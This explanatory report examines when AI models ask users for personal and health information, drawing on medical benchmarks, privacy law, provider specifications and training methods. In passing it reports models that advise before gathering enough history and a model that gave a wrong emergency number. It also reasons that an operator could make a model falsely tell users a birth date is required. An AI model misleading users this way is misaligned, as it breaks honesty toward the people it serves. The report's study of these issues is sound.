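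Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

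Missing information was part of the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the user never mentioned the rest.

But better questions would have closed only part of the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. Incomplete descriptions and misread messages could explain that 26-point drop. The rate fell at least another 34 points between the models' suggestions and users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones.

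The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a written scenario, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a sick person would fare with a current assistant. But users probably still have trouble knowing what to mention, a problem doctors deal with by interviewing the patient. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), 15 people thought aloud while they used a chatbot to research problems such as migraine and high blood pressure. The researchers point out that people often struggle to phrase useful prompts, and that general-purpose chatbots give them little guidance.

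### How HealthBench scores a question

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, includes a theme called context seeking. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most informative facts. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, and a language model judges which ones a reply meets. Each criterion adds or subtracts points:

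Score = points from all criteria met ÷ total positive points available.

Suppose a user writes, "My mother keeps falling. What should we do?" Hypothetical grading criteria might give 8 points for asking whether she has hit her head, 5 for asking what medicines she takes, and 3 for suggesting that the family remove loose rugs. They might subtract 6 for calling falls a normal part of aging. A reply that asks about medicines and mentions the rugs scores 8 out of 16, or 50%. Also asking for her date of birth and home address would not lower the score, because no criterion penalizes unnecessary questions.

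Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. On the main test, a reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A 200-character reply that only asks a question gains almost 11 points, so a model loses fewer points by asking first and answering later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these length-adjusted scores:

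| Version of the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' uses | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus, on critical behaviors | 95.5 | 95.5 |

All these scores combine context seeking with other skills, so they don't show how well either model asks for context. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", beyond which higher scores mean little. Results from different laboratories also aren't comparable. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, eight points more than OpenAI does, and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

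OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another comparison, in which physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations and a separate panel compared these with replies from OpenAI's models. The paper reports that the physicians failed to ask for needed context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and writing one reply is a poor test of how a doctor would question a patient in person.

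### How much of the history current models get

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 20 recent models in consultations with simulated patients and scored how much of the expected medical questioning each consultation covered. Scores ranged from 39.7 for GPT-6 Luna to 62.3 for MiniMax M3. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.0, Claude Opus 5.5 59.9 and GPT-6 Astra 59.0.

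GPT-6 Sol scored only 41.0, but 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs patients expressed. It did what patients asked and still missed much of their history, so patient satisfaction would be a poor way to detect when an assistant asks too little.

All 20 models also covered more of the history with a well-informed patient who volunteered information than with a private, hurried patient who knew little about medicine. In one case, GPT-6 Sol covered 69% with the first patient and 27% with the second. An assistant therefore needs to ask more questions when a patient volunteers little. Getting a full history from real patients may be even harder, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated users did better than people with the same models.

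In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models recognize when they don't yet know enough to recommend a level of care. They rebuilt real medical exchanges as a series of messages, each adding information, and labeled the right next step after each one. When that step was to ask for more information, 11 models chose it 19% of the time. When given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, they chose it 33.5% of the time. The models' most common mistake was to recommend a routine visit to a doctor before they had enough information.

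The other replies may also have contained questions, because the researchers assigned each reply one main action, and a reply that asked questions after giving advice could count as advice. In their example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT told the user to sit down, listed more than a dozen emergency signs, went through possible causes and only then asked four questions. The information was relevant, but a dizzy person might not have read as far as the questions. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have newer successors.

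Tests that allow only one reply can underrate a model that asks questions. Hua and colleagues cite a study of written cases in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that single-reply tests either forbid questions or treat an opening question as the final answer. In the paper's own experiment, about a third of the models' free-text answers included a question for the patient. It concludes that researchers still need to run an experiment that supplies scripted answers to those questions.

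### Emergency signs first, then what changes the advice

A sensible order is to rule out an emergency, ask for any facts that would change the advice, and then stop asking. The table illustrates this order with the dizzy user and is not a clinical protocol.

| Step | What to ask | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do you have any of these: chest pain, trouble breathing, a severe headache, confusion, trouble speaking, or weakness on one side? One yes is enough." | A yes means calling an ambulance now |
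| 2 | "Have you started a new medicine or changed a dose recently?" | A yes means contacting a pharmacist or doctor about it |
| 3 | "Does it happen when you stand up, or does the room seem to spin?" | Which self-care to suggest and what kind of appointment to book |
| Stop | Name, date of birth, occupation, full medical history | Nothing at this point |

The assistant should tell the user to sit down before it asks anything, because that is safe whatever the cause. If the first message mentions sudden weakness on one side, the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance without asking anything, because a question could delay treatment for a stroke.

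Step 1 asks about several signs in one question because they all lead to the same action, as in the earlier question about reasons to avoid ibuprofen. After that, it is usually better to ask one thing at a time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents, gives lower marks to an assistant that consistently asks several questions at once when it should ask them separately.

Step 2 may lead to a more sensitive question, such as which medicine the user takes. If she doesn't want to say, the assistant can give a conditional answer that covers the likely medicines. But if most people wouldn't know the fact about themselves, such as whether they have kidney disease in the painkiller example, the assistant should default to the safe advice.

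Tests of medical AI could reward models for limiting their questions as well as for asking them. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has evaluators decide beforehand which questions are essential and which are only useful. A model gets a low mark if it misses an essential question or asks it too late to affect the decision. The rubric's standard for good questioning also includes avoiding unnecessary questions, so a model couldn't improve its score by asking about everything.

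### Asking about suicidal thoughts

Suppose a user writes, "I can't do this anymore." She may mean her job, or she may be thinking of killing herself. An assistant that replies with tips on managing her workload has guessed, and if the guess is wrong, she could die. The assistant should ask plainly whether she is having thoughts of suicide.

Clinical evidence doesn't support the fear, which sometimes keeps people from asking about suicide, that the question will put the idea into someone's head. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned more than 2,000 American high school students to take a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal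 ideation?*, Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked.

The people in those studies answered researchers and clinicians, often with trained staff available to help. The findings make it unlikely that the question itself is harmful, but they don't show that a chatbot handles the answer well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about self-harm. That test measures the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so it doesn't show whether the model asked directly when it should have.

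If the user says yes, the assistant should first give her a way to reach help immediately, in case she stops replying. It then needs to know how immediate the danger is, so it can ask whether she has a plan, whether she has the means to carry it out, and whether she might act on it soon. Her answers determine whether to direct her to a crisis line or an ambulance, and whether to suggest that someone stay with her. The assistant doesn't need her name or a history of her childhood.

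A user's answer to a question about suicide is also very sensitive. A provider's safety filters may send the conversation to human reviewers, and OpenAI describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. The assistant therefore shouldn't promise confidentiality to encourage an answer. If the user asks who will see the answer, the assistant should say what it knows.

### Asking where the user is

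An emergency number is useless in the wrong country. One model in the British trial recommended a partial American phone number and Australia's "Triple Zero" in the same conversation, when it should have given 999.

An assistant needs to know only the user's country to choose an emergency number or a crisis line. The app may already have the country from the phone's settings, though these can be wrong if the user is traveling. If the assistant doesn't know the country and the danger is immediate, it should say "Call your local emergency number, such as 999 in the UK or 911 in the US" instead of waiting for a reply. The emergency operator will ask for the address, so the assistant needs it only if it is contacting emergency services itself.

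The user's country can matter in less urgent cases too, because medicines have different names in different countries and some are available without a prescription only in certain ones. To find a nearby clinic, the assistant needs a town or postcode, but a user who would rather not share her location can search for a clinic herself.

### HIPAA and the chatbots it doesn't cover

American users may assume that health privacy law protects their answers to these questions. The main federal law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to certain organizations, mainly health insurers and most health care providers, and to companies that handle health data for them.

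HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard requires the organizations it covers to limit health information to what is needed for the purpose, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *AskWearables*. A hospital billing an insurer, for example, shouldn't attach the patient's whole record. But the standard doesn't apply when a provider requests or receives information to treat someone. A doctor can't always know beforehand which old test results will matter, and making her justify each one would be dangerous.

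The standard also doesn't directly limit what a provider may ask a patient. It covers how organizations use and disclose health information, and what they request from each other. A hospital's assistant therefore has a lot of freedom under HIPAA to ask about medicines before a procedure, although the hospital must protect the answers.

Someone who describes the same symptoms to a consumer chatbot usually has no HIPAA protection, because the company isn't her health care provider or insurer and doesn't work for one. Its chatbot can ask the same questions as the hospital's assistant, but the company doesn't have the same duties. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to many health apps and treats an unauthorized disclosure as a breach, but it protects the user only after the app has her information.

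Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer to regulating what an assistant may ask. A company must have consent to collect consumer health data unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the person requested. A chatbot can ask about a user's medicines to answer her question about dizziness, but it needs her consent to collect the same information for advertising. The law also covers health information that companies infer from other data, such as a shop's guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant.

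### Medical records and wearables

Connecting medical records can save a user from remembering her medicines or test results. If she takes nine medicines, a pharmacy's list may well be more accurate than her memory. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records and wellness apps, and Anthropic introduced similar connections for paying Claude users in the United States.

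Linking medical records has drawbacks similar to those of linking a bank account. The assistant doesn't need twenty years of records to answer a question about one blood test, and those records may include an abortion or treatment for addiction. Records can also be out of date, and they usually don't include ibuprofen bought at the supermarket, so the assistant still has to ask what the user is taking now.

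For data from watches and fitness trackers, Kodathala and colleagues built a system that gives an assistant the answer to a question without the data behind it. It works as follows:

1. The assistant passes on a question, such as "Did I sleep badly last night?"
2. A language model that can't see the stored data turns the question into a precise query.
3. Ordinary software checks what the user has permitted this assistant to learn, and for what purpose.
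4. Other software computes the answer and releases it in the least detailed form that will do. The four levels are a yes-or-no flag, a category, specific values and raw data.

The system compares each reading with the user's own recent history. Suppose the middle half of her nights range from 6.5 to 7.5 hours of sleep. If she slept 5.5 hours last night, that is one hour below the range, equal to the range's full width, and the system classifies it as "moderately below usual". The assistant can use that phrase without seeing six weeks of sleep times, workouts and body weight.

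The researchers compared this system with two others, one that put the user's exported data in the prompt and one that gave the model unrestricted tools for fetching it. They tested nine models on 100 questions about invented people. The system's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than with the exported data, but the gap shrank to about 7 points when they excluded runs that hit a length limit and a question that favored their system. In separate privacy tests, the system leaked information in 0.3% of runs (1 of 300), compared with 55.0% for the exported data and 23.7% for the unrestricted tools.

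The system did worse on an existing set of questions about wearable data. It correctly refused more of the unanswerable questions, but got 50% of the answerable ones right, compared with 56% for the exported data. After the researchers made two changes, the result depended on how they judged the answers. The two approaches tied at 55% when judged against the questions as worded, but the system scored 40% and the exported data 47% when judged against the test's own labels.

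Restricting data can also lead an assistant to ask too little. The system blocks blood glucose and heart-rhythm data unless the user specifically permits access, and those readings might explain her dizziness. If an assistant can't get a relevant reading, it should tell the user which one would help and let her decide whether to share it.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In most of these examples, the user decides what to do with the advice, but in October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system run by Nolla Health can issue a first prescription for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

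Even those treatments depend on the patient's answers. Doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, so a question about pregnancy that would be intrusive in a clothes shop can be essential here. A physician who reviews the prescription may also rely on the AI system's questions, and if it never asked about pregnancy, the prescription could look reasonable to them.

Utah already had a pilot for renewing prescriptions. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that the system first checks the patient's identity and that she is in Utah. It then asks about her symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in her health and whether she has been taking the medicine as prescribed. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in a letter, arguing that every refill requires a new clinical assessment to adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions. The system's questions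 cover many of those points, but a patient can't report a rise in blood pressure that she hasn't measured.

Nolla accepted limits on what it does with patients' answers in return for permission to prescribe. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits the company from selling or transferring user data to third parties. The exceptions include transfers to pharmacies filling a prescription, technical contractors, state-approved auditors and anyone the patient chooses, as well as transfers required by legal orders. The company also can't use its terms of service to escape legal liability for physical harm caused by the AI system, including harm from a prescription made without asking a necessary question.

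## Writing the rules for asking into specifications and prompts

Utah wrote its limits on Nolla into a signed agreement. Most assistants operate without one, so what they ask depends mainly on the provider's published rules for its models and the operator's system prompt. The published rules only partly cover the questions an assistant asks users about themselves, and operators have to fill the gaps.

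### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has since revised the October 2025 version. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, plus "a few other small changes", but mention no change to the rules on privacy or clarifying questions.

The section "Protect people's privacy" in the October version covers what the model tells users about other people. For example, a model may give out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal cell number. None of the section's examples involves an assistant asking users about themselves, though other rules are more relevant to that.

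| Rule | Authority level | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other objectives | Root | The model may not accumulate data or credentials for its own ends | Whether it may collect them because an operator wants them |
| Clarifying questions | Guideline | The model should weigh the cost of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking | How much a sensitive answer adds to the cost |
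| Side effects | Root | The model should be wary of sending data to a site that requests more than the task needs | Whether its own questions must pass the same test |
| Illicit behavior | Root | The model must never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse | Other questions about her reasons |
| Applicable law | System | An operator can't order an illegal question | How the model finds out which law applies |

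The rule on clarifying questions takes into account the user's time but not her privacy, much like the formula that penalized a question about HIV the same as one about airlines. Under the rule, the model should also try to fill gaps from context, files or the web before asking her. That saves effort when the missing fact is a time zone, but it could lead the model to look through her calendar when the missing fact is a pregnancy. OpenAI separately requires agents to agree with the user on what they may access, and to keep that access narrow, but this doesn't help much once she has connected the calendar for something else.

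OpenAI wants its models to ask for some health information. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it's ibuprofen. In other examples, the approved reply asks too little. The model tells a user who gets dizzy on standing up that "certain medications" can be the cause, but doesn't ask whether he takes any. Another user has lost his job, can't pay his rent and wants to know where to buy a rope. The printed part of the approved reply expresses concern and suggests a helpline, but doesn't ask whether he is thinking of suicide. OpenAI wrote these examples to illustrate other points, such as not making a firm diagnosis, but a model could also learn from them not to ask.

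In small talk, OpenAI wants the model to ask questions to better suit the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going". A companion chatbot that asked about a user's love life just to prolong the chat would break that rule.

### Usage policies and rules for apps

Providers also have usage policies, which bind the businesses and people who use their models. Anthropic's policy prohibits soliciting private information, such as health data or non-public contact details, without permission. Because the rule depends on permission and not on whether the information is needed, the shoe shop could argue that a customer who typed in her birth date had given permission.

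The rules for apps that run inside a chatbot are closer to data minimization. In its late 2025 guidelines for ChatGPT apps, OpenAI told developers to collect only the data a tool needs and not to add fields just because they might prove useful. It also banned apps from collecting payment card details, protected health information, government identifiers, passwords and API keys. Read literally, the health ban would stop a pharmacy's app from asking a customer whether she takes warfarin. Rules like these also need enforcement, since auditors of ChatGPT's earlier "Actions" found that some collected data OpenAI had prohibited.

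### When the operator asks for too much

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its own root rules come first, followed by its system rules, the operator's instructions (which it calls developer instructions), the user's instructions, and finally guidelines. When two instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one applies.

Suppose the shoe shop's system prompt reads, "Get the customer's date of birth before answering any question." The model would probably reason as follows:

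1. No root or system rule clearly forbids the question. European data protection law may do so, but the model would have to know where the customer is and why the shop wants the date.
2. The guideline on clarifying questions discourages trivial ones, but the operator's instruction outranks it.
3. If the customer replies that she would rather not say, her message ranks below the operator's too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a math tutor keeps giving hints when a student demands the full solution, because the operator asked for hints.

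So the model will probably keep asking. This is an inference, because OpenAI gives no example of an operator collecting unnecessary data and allows the model to push back politely when an instruction goes against the user's interests.

The customer may at least find out why she can't get an answer. When an operator's instruction changes the reply, the model must not apply it in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked the instruction confidential. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user wants miles, the model explains that it can't use miles and answers in kilometers. Similarly, the shop's assistant could explain that it needs a birth date before it can continue.

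An operator can override even this protection, because the general rule against lying ranks at the user level. In another example, an operator tells its chatbot to be evasive about which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves of the evasive reply. A shop could apparently tell its assistant to say a birth date is required when it isn't. OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies, but it could act against the shop on those grounds only after customers had given their birth dates.

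OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects operators with overly restrictive rules to lose business. Competition does little to limit unnecessary questions because, as the King's College trial suggests, customers may see nothing wrong with them and so have no reason to switch.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, so it could probably follow a shoe shop's instruction to ask customers for their birthdays. It should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows, and it should refuse to help with illegal action against users, including unauthorized data collection, whatever the operator wants.

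### A shop that wants birthdays and a clinic that wants insurance numbers

A model given a doubtful instruction could defer to the operator, ask but tell the user that answering is optional, or decline to ask. The table compares these responses for the shop and for a clinic whose system prompt reads, "Get the patient's insurance number before booking."

| Response | Shop | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | The customer gives her birth date to learn the returns policy | The patient books, and the clinic can check her coverage |
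| Ask, but call it optional | She can skip it, or answer if she wants a birthday discount | This suits patients who pay for themselves, but misleads others if the clinic turns away anyone without a number |
| Decline | She gets her answer and misses the discount | She can't book, or gets a bill she didn't expect |

The argument for deferring is that the model has only the prompt. It has no access to the clinic's billing software or its contracts with insurers, and a new receptionist in the same position would ask for the number. But a model that accepts any plausible reason will ask for almost anything, because nearly every field has one. The shop, for example, could justify asking for a birth date by mentioning birthday discounts.

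Telling a patient that a question is optional works only if the question really is optional. If the booking software rejects a blank field, the patient will waste time finding that out. If the assistant refuses to ask the question, it overrules the business on a guess, and the business may just move the question to a web form.

A better rule is to accept the operator's judgment about what a task needs, but ask only users who want that task done. The clinic's assistant should ask for an insurance number when a patient books, but not when she wants the opening hours. The shop's assistant should ask for a birthday only when a customer joins the discount scheme. Both assistants should tell the user truthfully whether she can skip the question.

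A model should still decline some instructions outright, such as those to ask for a password in the chat or to ask someone applying alone for an unsecured loan in Ohio whether she is married.

### Lists, schemas and principles

The simplest rule is a list of information the assistant must not ask for. Developers can check it with ordinary software, and operators can't easily dispute it. But a ban that suits a clothes shop may not suit a pharmacy, and a list misses facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together. A list of bans also never requires the assistant to ask anything, so an assistant could follow it and still recommend ibuprofen to a man on warfarin without asking what medicines he takes.

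A schema gives each field a purpose and a condition for asking. The clinic's schema could list the insurance number with the purpose "to check that your plan covers this visit" and the condition that the patient is booking and plans to use insurance. A schema can require questions as well as limit them. It works well for bookings and applications, but nobody can list every field that might matter in an open conversation. An operator can also give every field a vague purpose, such as "to improve our service". And a model may treat the schema as a form to complete and ask for everything on it.

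A general principle, such as "ask only for what you need", covers situations that nobody foresaw. But the model has to work out what it needs, and models did this badly in the experiments on minimal prompts. OpenAI gives a similar reason for writing specific defaults, arguing that working out behavior from high-level principles during a conversation is impractical and makes models less predictable. Models also tend to follow a specific order from the operator over a vague principle, and an auditor will struggle to prove that anyone broke such a principle.

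The three forms fail in different cases, so an operator can combine them by using a short list for passwords and similar secrets, a schema for routine tasks, and a principle for everything else.

### Putting a necessity check into the instructions

A principle becomes more reliable if the model has to apply it as a separate step. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, built such a step into an assistant with long-term memory. Their system, SP-Mem, keeps a searchable memory in which it has masked or generalized private details, and stores the exact values separately. When a user makes a request, it works as follows:

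1. Before searching its memory, the assistant lists the information that the task requires.
2. It checks whether any of that information is private. If not, it uses only the masked memory.
3. If the task does require private information, it asks the user for permission.
4. If she agrees, it retrieves only the exact values the task needs. If she refuses, it continues with the masked memory.

If an assistant already knows a user's tastes, it can recommend a dinner without asking her for anything, because it doesn't need her home address. SP-Mem requests permission to use facts it already holds, but an operator could apply the same check before the assistant asks for a new fact, by telling the model to name the task, list the information the task requires, cross off what the model already has, and ask only for the rest.

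Wang and colleagues tested the system on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users, in areas such as finance and medicine. For each task, they had specified the private facts it required, in effect a schema hidden from the assistant. They measured over-asking by precision, the share of permission requests that were necessary, and under-asking by recall, the share of necessary requests that the assistant made. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks require a private fact, and an assistant asks permission in 50 tasks, including 36 of those 40. Its precision is 72%, because 14 requests were unnecessary, and its recall is 90%, because it missed four.

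The paper reports better personalization and less unnecessary exposure than with other memory systems. But the researchers decided beforehand whether each invented user would agree, so the test can't show how real people respond to repeated requests. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations can get users into the habit of approving everything.

### A sample clause and schema

An operator could put this clause in its system prompt:

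> If you can help without personal information, do so. Ask for a fact about the user only if her answer could change what you say or do next, or if the law or a tool requires it. Wait until the step that needs it, ask for the least detail that will do, and explain why you need it. Tell her truthfully whether she can skip it. If she declines, help as far as you can and don't ask again for the same task. Before giving advice that could injure someone, ask about anything that would make it dangerous, or give a warning that covers those cases. In an emergency, tell her how to get help before asking anything. Never ask for a password, PIN, card security code or access token in the chat. For tasks in the field schema, follow the schema.

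The part about dangerous advice would make an assistant ask about warfarin, or at least warn about it, before recommending ibuprofen.

The clinic's schema could look like this:

| Field | When to ask | Reason to give | Least detail | If she declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for visit | She wants to book | "So I can book the right kind of appointment" | A category, such as "skin" or "injury" | Offer a general appointment |
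| Date of birth | She has chosen a time | "To find your record" | Full date | Offer to book by phone |
| Insurance number | She is booking and plans to use insurance | "To check that your plan covers this visit" | Member number, on a secure form | Hold the appointment and explain that she may have to pay |
| Blood thinners | She is booking a procedure that could cause bleeding | "You may need to prepare differently" | Yes or no | Ask a nurse to call her before the procedure |

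The column for refusals makes the clinic decide whether it needs each field. If its staff write "carry on as normal" there, the field is optional and they should consider deleting it. The booking software can also enforce part of the schema, for instance by not accepting an insurance number until the patient has chosen a time.

A clause in an operator's prompt can't restrain an operator that wants too much data, so the provider would have to adopt it. If the clause were a guideline in OpenAI's chain of command, any system prompt with an instruction to collect birth dates would override it. If it were a root rule, the model could dispute the clinic's need for insurance numbers. A provider could instead make a few parts binding on operators, such as the ban on requesting passwords, the duty to be truthful about whether an answer is optional, and the rule that emergencies come first. OpenAI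 already has a root rule about preventing imminent harm, which should cover the emergencies. The rest could be a default that operators may change.

### Stricter rules for children and teenagers

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These services generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information. They also may not require a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game, a prize offer or another activity.

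Suppose a quiz chatbot tells a nine-year-old, "Tell me your full name and your school, and we'll start!" The quiz needs neither, and a nickname would do for the scoreboard. A parent's consent wouldn't make the question acceptable, because the limit on what a company can demand is separate from the consent requirement. If the company let children skip the question, it would no longer be demanding an answer, but it would still need consent to collect one. A child may also not realize that she can ignore a friendly character's question, even if it's optional.

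An assistant needs some idea of a user's age to apply special rules to children, but asking every user for a birth date would be over-asking. OpenAI can vary its rules by age through system messages, so the app can tell the model that a user is a minor without the model asking. If the assistant has to ask, an age band is enough, and the question shouldn't hint at which answer gives access to the service. A company with a general audience may prefer not to ask, because COPPA's duties apply once it learns that a user is nine.

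COPPA doesn't cover teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's release notes, under these principles the model should intervene early when there is a credible risk and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. The notes don't mention limits on the personal information the model may request from teenagers.

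If a 14-year-old asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take, the assistant should ask her age and whether she has already taken any today. It doesn't need her name or school. If she has taken too many, it should tell her to get medical help immediately and ask whether an adult is nearby.

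## Training a model to ask for what it needs and no more

Requiring an assistant to ask a 14-year-old how many tablets she has taken does little good if the model has been trained to answer straight away. Developers can also train a model to ask, and their methods for teaching useful questions have improved a lot since 2024. Methods for teaching restraint exist too, but they mostly limit what a model reveals about its user rather than what it asks for.

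### How ordinary training can go wrong in both directions

In ordinary preference training, people compare two replies to the same message, and developers train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that this discourages questions. A rater who doesn't see how the conversation continues may prefer "Take ibuprofen" to "Do you take any other medicines?" because the question seems only to delay the answer.

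The effect is better supported than the explanation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that linked preference training to fewer follow-up questions. The evidence on the explanation comes from Zhang and colleagues, who built a reward model (a program that imitates raters' choices) from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They used it to pick the better of several clarifying questions, then trained three language models on its picks. One model's final answers improved, and the other two hardly changed. So single-reply ratings seem to identify good questions poorly, but the experiment doesn't show that these ratings taught commercial assistants to stop asking.

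When assistants don't ask, some users have to do more work than others. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) points out that users must volunteer every access need, which is hard for people who type slowly or get interrupted by voice modes.

Rewards for engagement or personalization may teach a model to ask for more personal information than it needs, because a question keeps the conversation going and the answer helps the model personalize later replies. The evidence is indirect. In *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026), crowd workers rated interview questions and preferred the long, polished ones from prompted language models to those real interviewers had asked. Whether an engagement reward makes a model ask more personal questions is still unknown.

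### Judging a question by what follows

The two 2024 papers both proposed judging a question by the answer it eventually leads to. STaR-GATE does this by self-training:

1. GPT-4 reads an invented user's full profile and writes an ideal reply to her request.
2. A small model that can't see the profile holds ten practice conversations with a simulated version of her.
3. Software keeps the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable.
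4. The researchers train the small model on that conversation, then repeat the process.

A model trained only on questions can lose the ability to answer and just keep asking, so the researchers also trained theirs on its own answers. After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original's on 72% of tasks. But any fact in the profile that makes the reply more personal counts as useful, whether it is a favorite sauce or a diagnosis.

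Zhang and colleagues labeled their training data by simulating later turns of the conversation. Their simulated users meant different things by the same question, such as one about "football", and each user answered the model's clarifying question. The researchers then labeled as preferred whichever first reply, the clarifying question or a direct answer, led the most users to the right answer, and they chose the direct answer in a tie. This works like a small necessity test because a question that improves nothing is rejected, but an intrusive question that helps only slightly can still be chosen.

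The method was better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When one model could choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to whole conversations. To score a reply, software plays out the next few turns with a simulated user and averages

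Reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

Length is the amount of text the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for length. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given.

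In a separate test on reading questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The interactivity score may be partly responsible, though the test didn't isolate its effect. The length penalty would do little to discourage personal questions, since "Are you HIV positive?" is four words long and can be answered in one.

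### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

More recent methods penalize bad questions directly. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to question users before a long research task, deducts points for questions that are trivial, repeated or off topic. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use one reward for what the model asks and another for when it asks. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

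Gain = log Pr(correct answer | conversation with her reply) − log Pr(correct answer | conversation without it).

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. When the model being trained calculated them instead, it learned to ask on only 23% of ambiguous questions.

The second reward adds 0.3 if the model asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous. It deducts 0.3 if the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns nothing extra. The table shows results for questions about financial tables, where the missing fact might be which year the user meant. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, with a maximum of 1.

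| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.48 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| With the gain reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| With the ambiguity reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

At the rates in the last row, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. It asked less often on ordinary trivia, on 6% to 9% of questions.

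Deciding whether to ask which year someone means is also much easier than deciding whether to ask about a pregnancy. The simulated user always cooperated and knew exactly what she wanted, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real people may respond differently. Their method, like the earlier ones, gives an unnecessary question about a diagnosis the same penalty as one about a date.

### Teaching a model what to keep to itself

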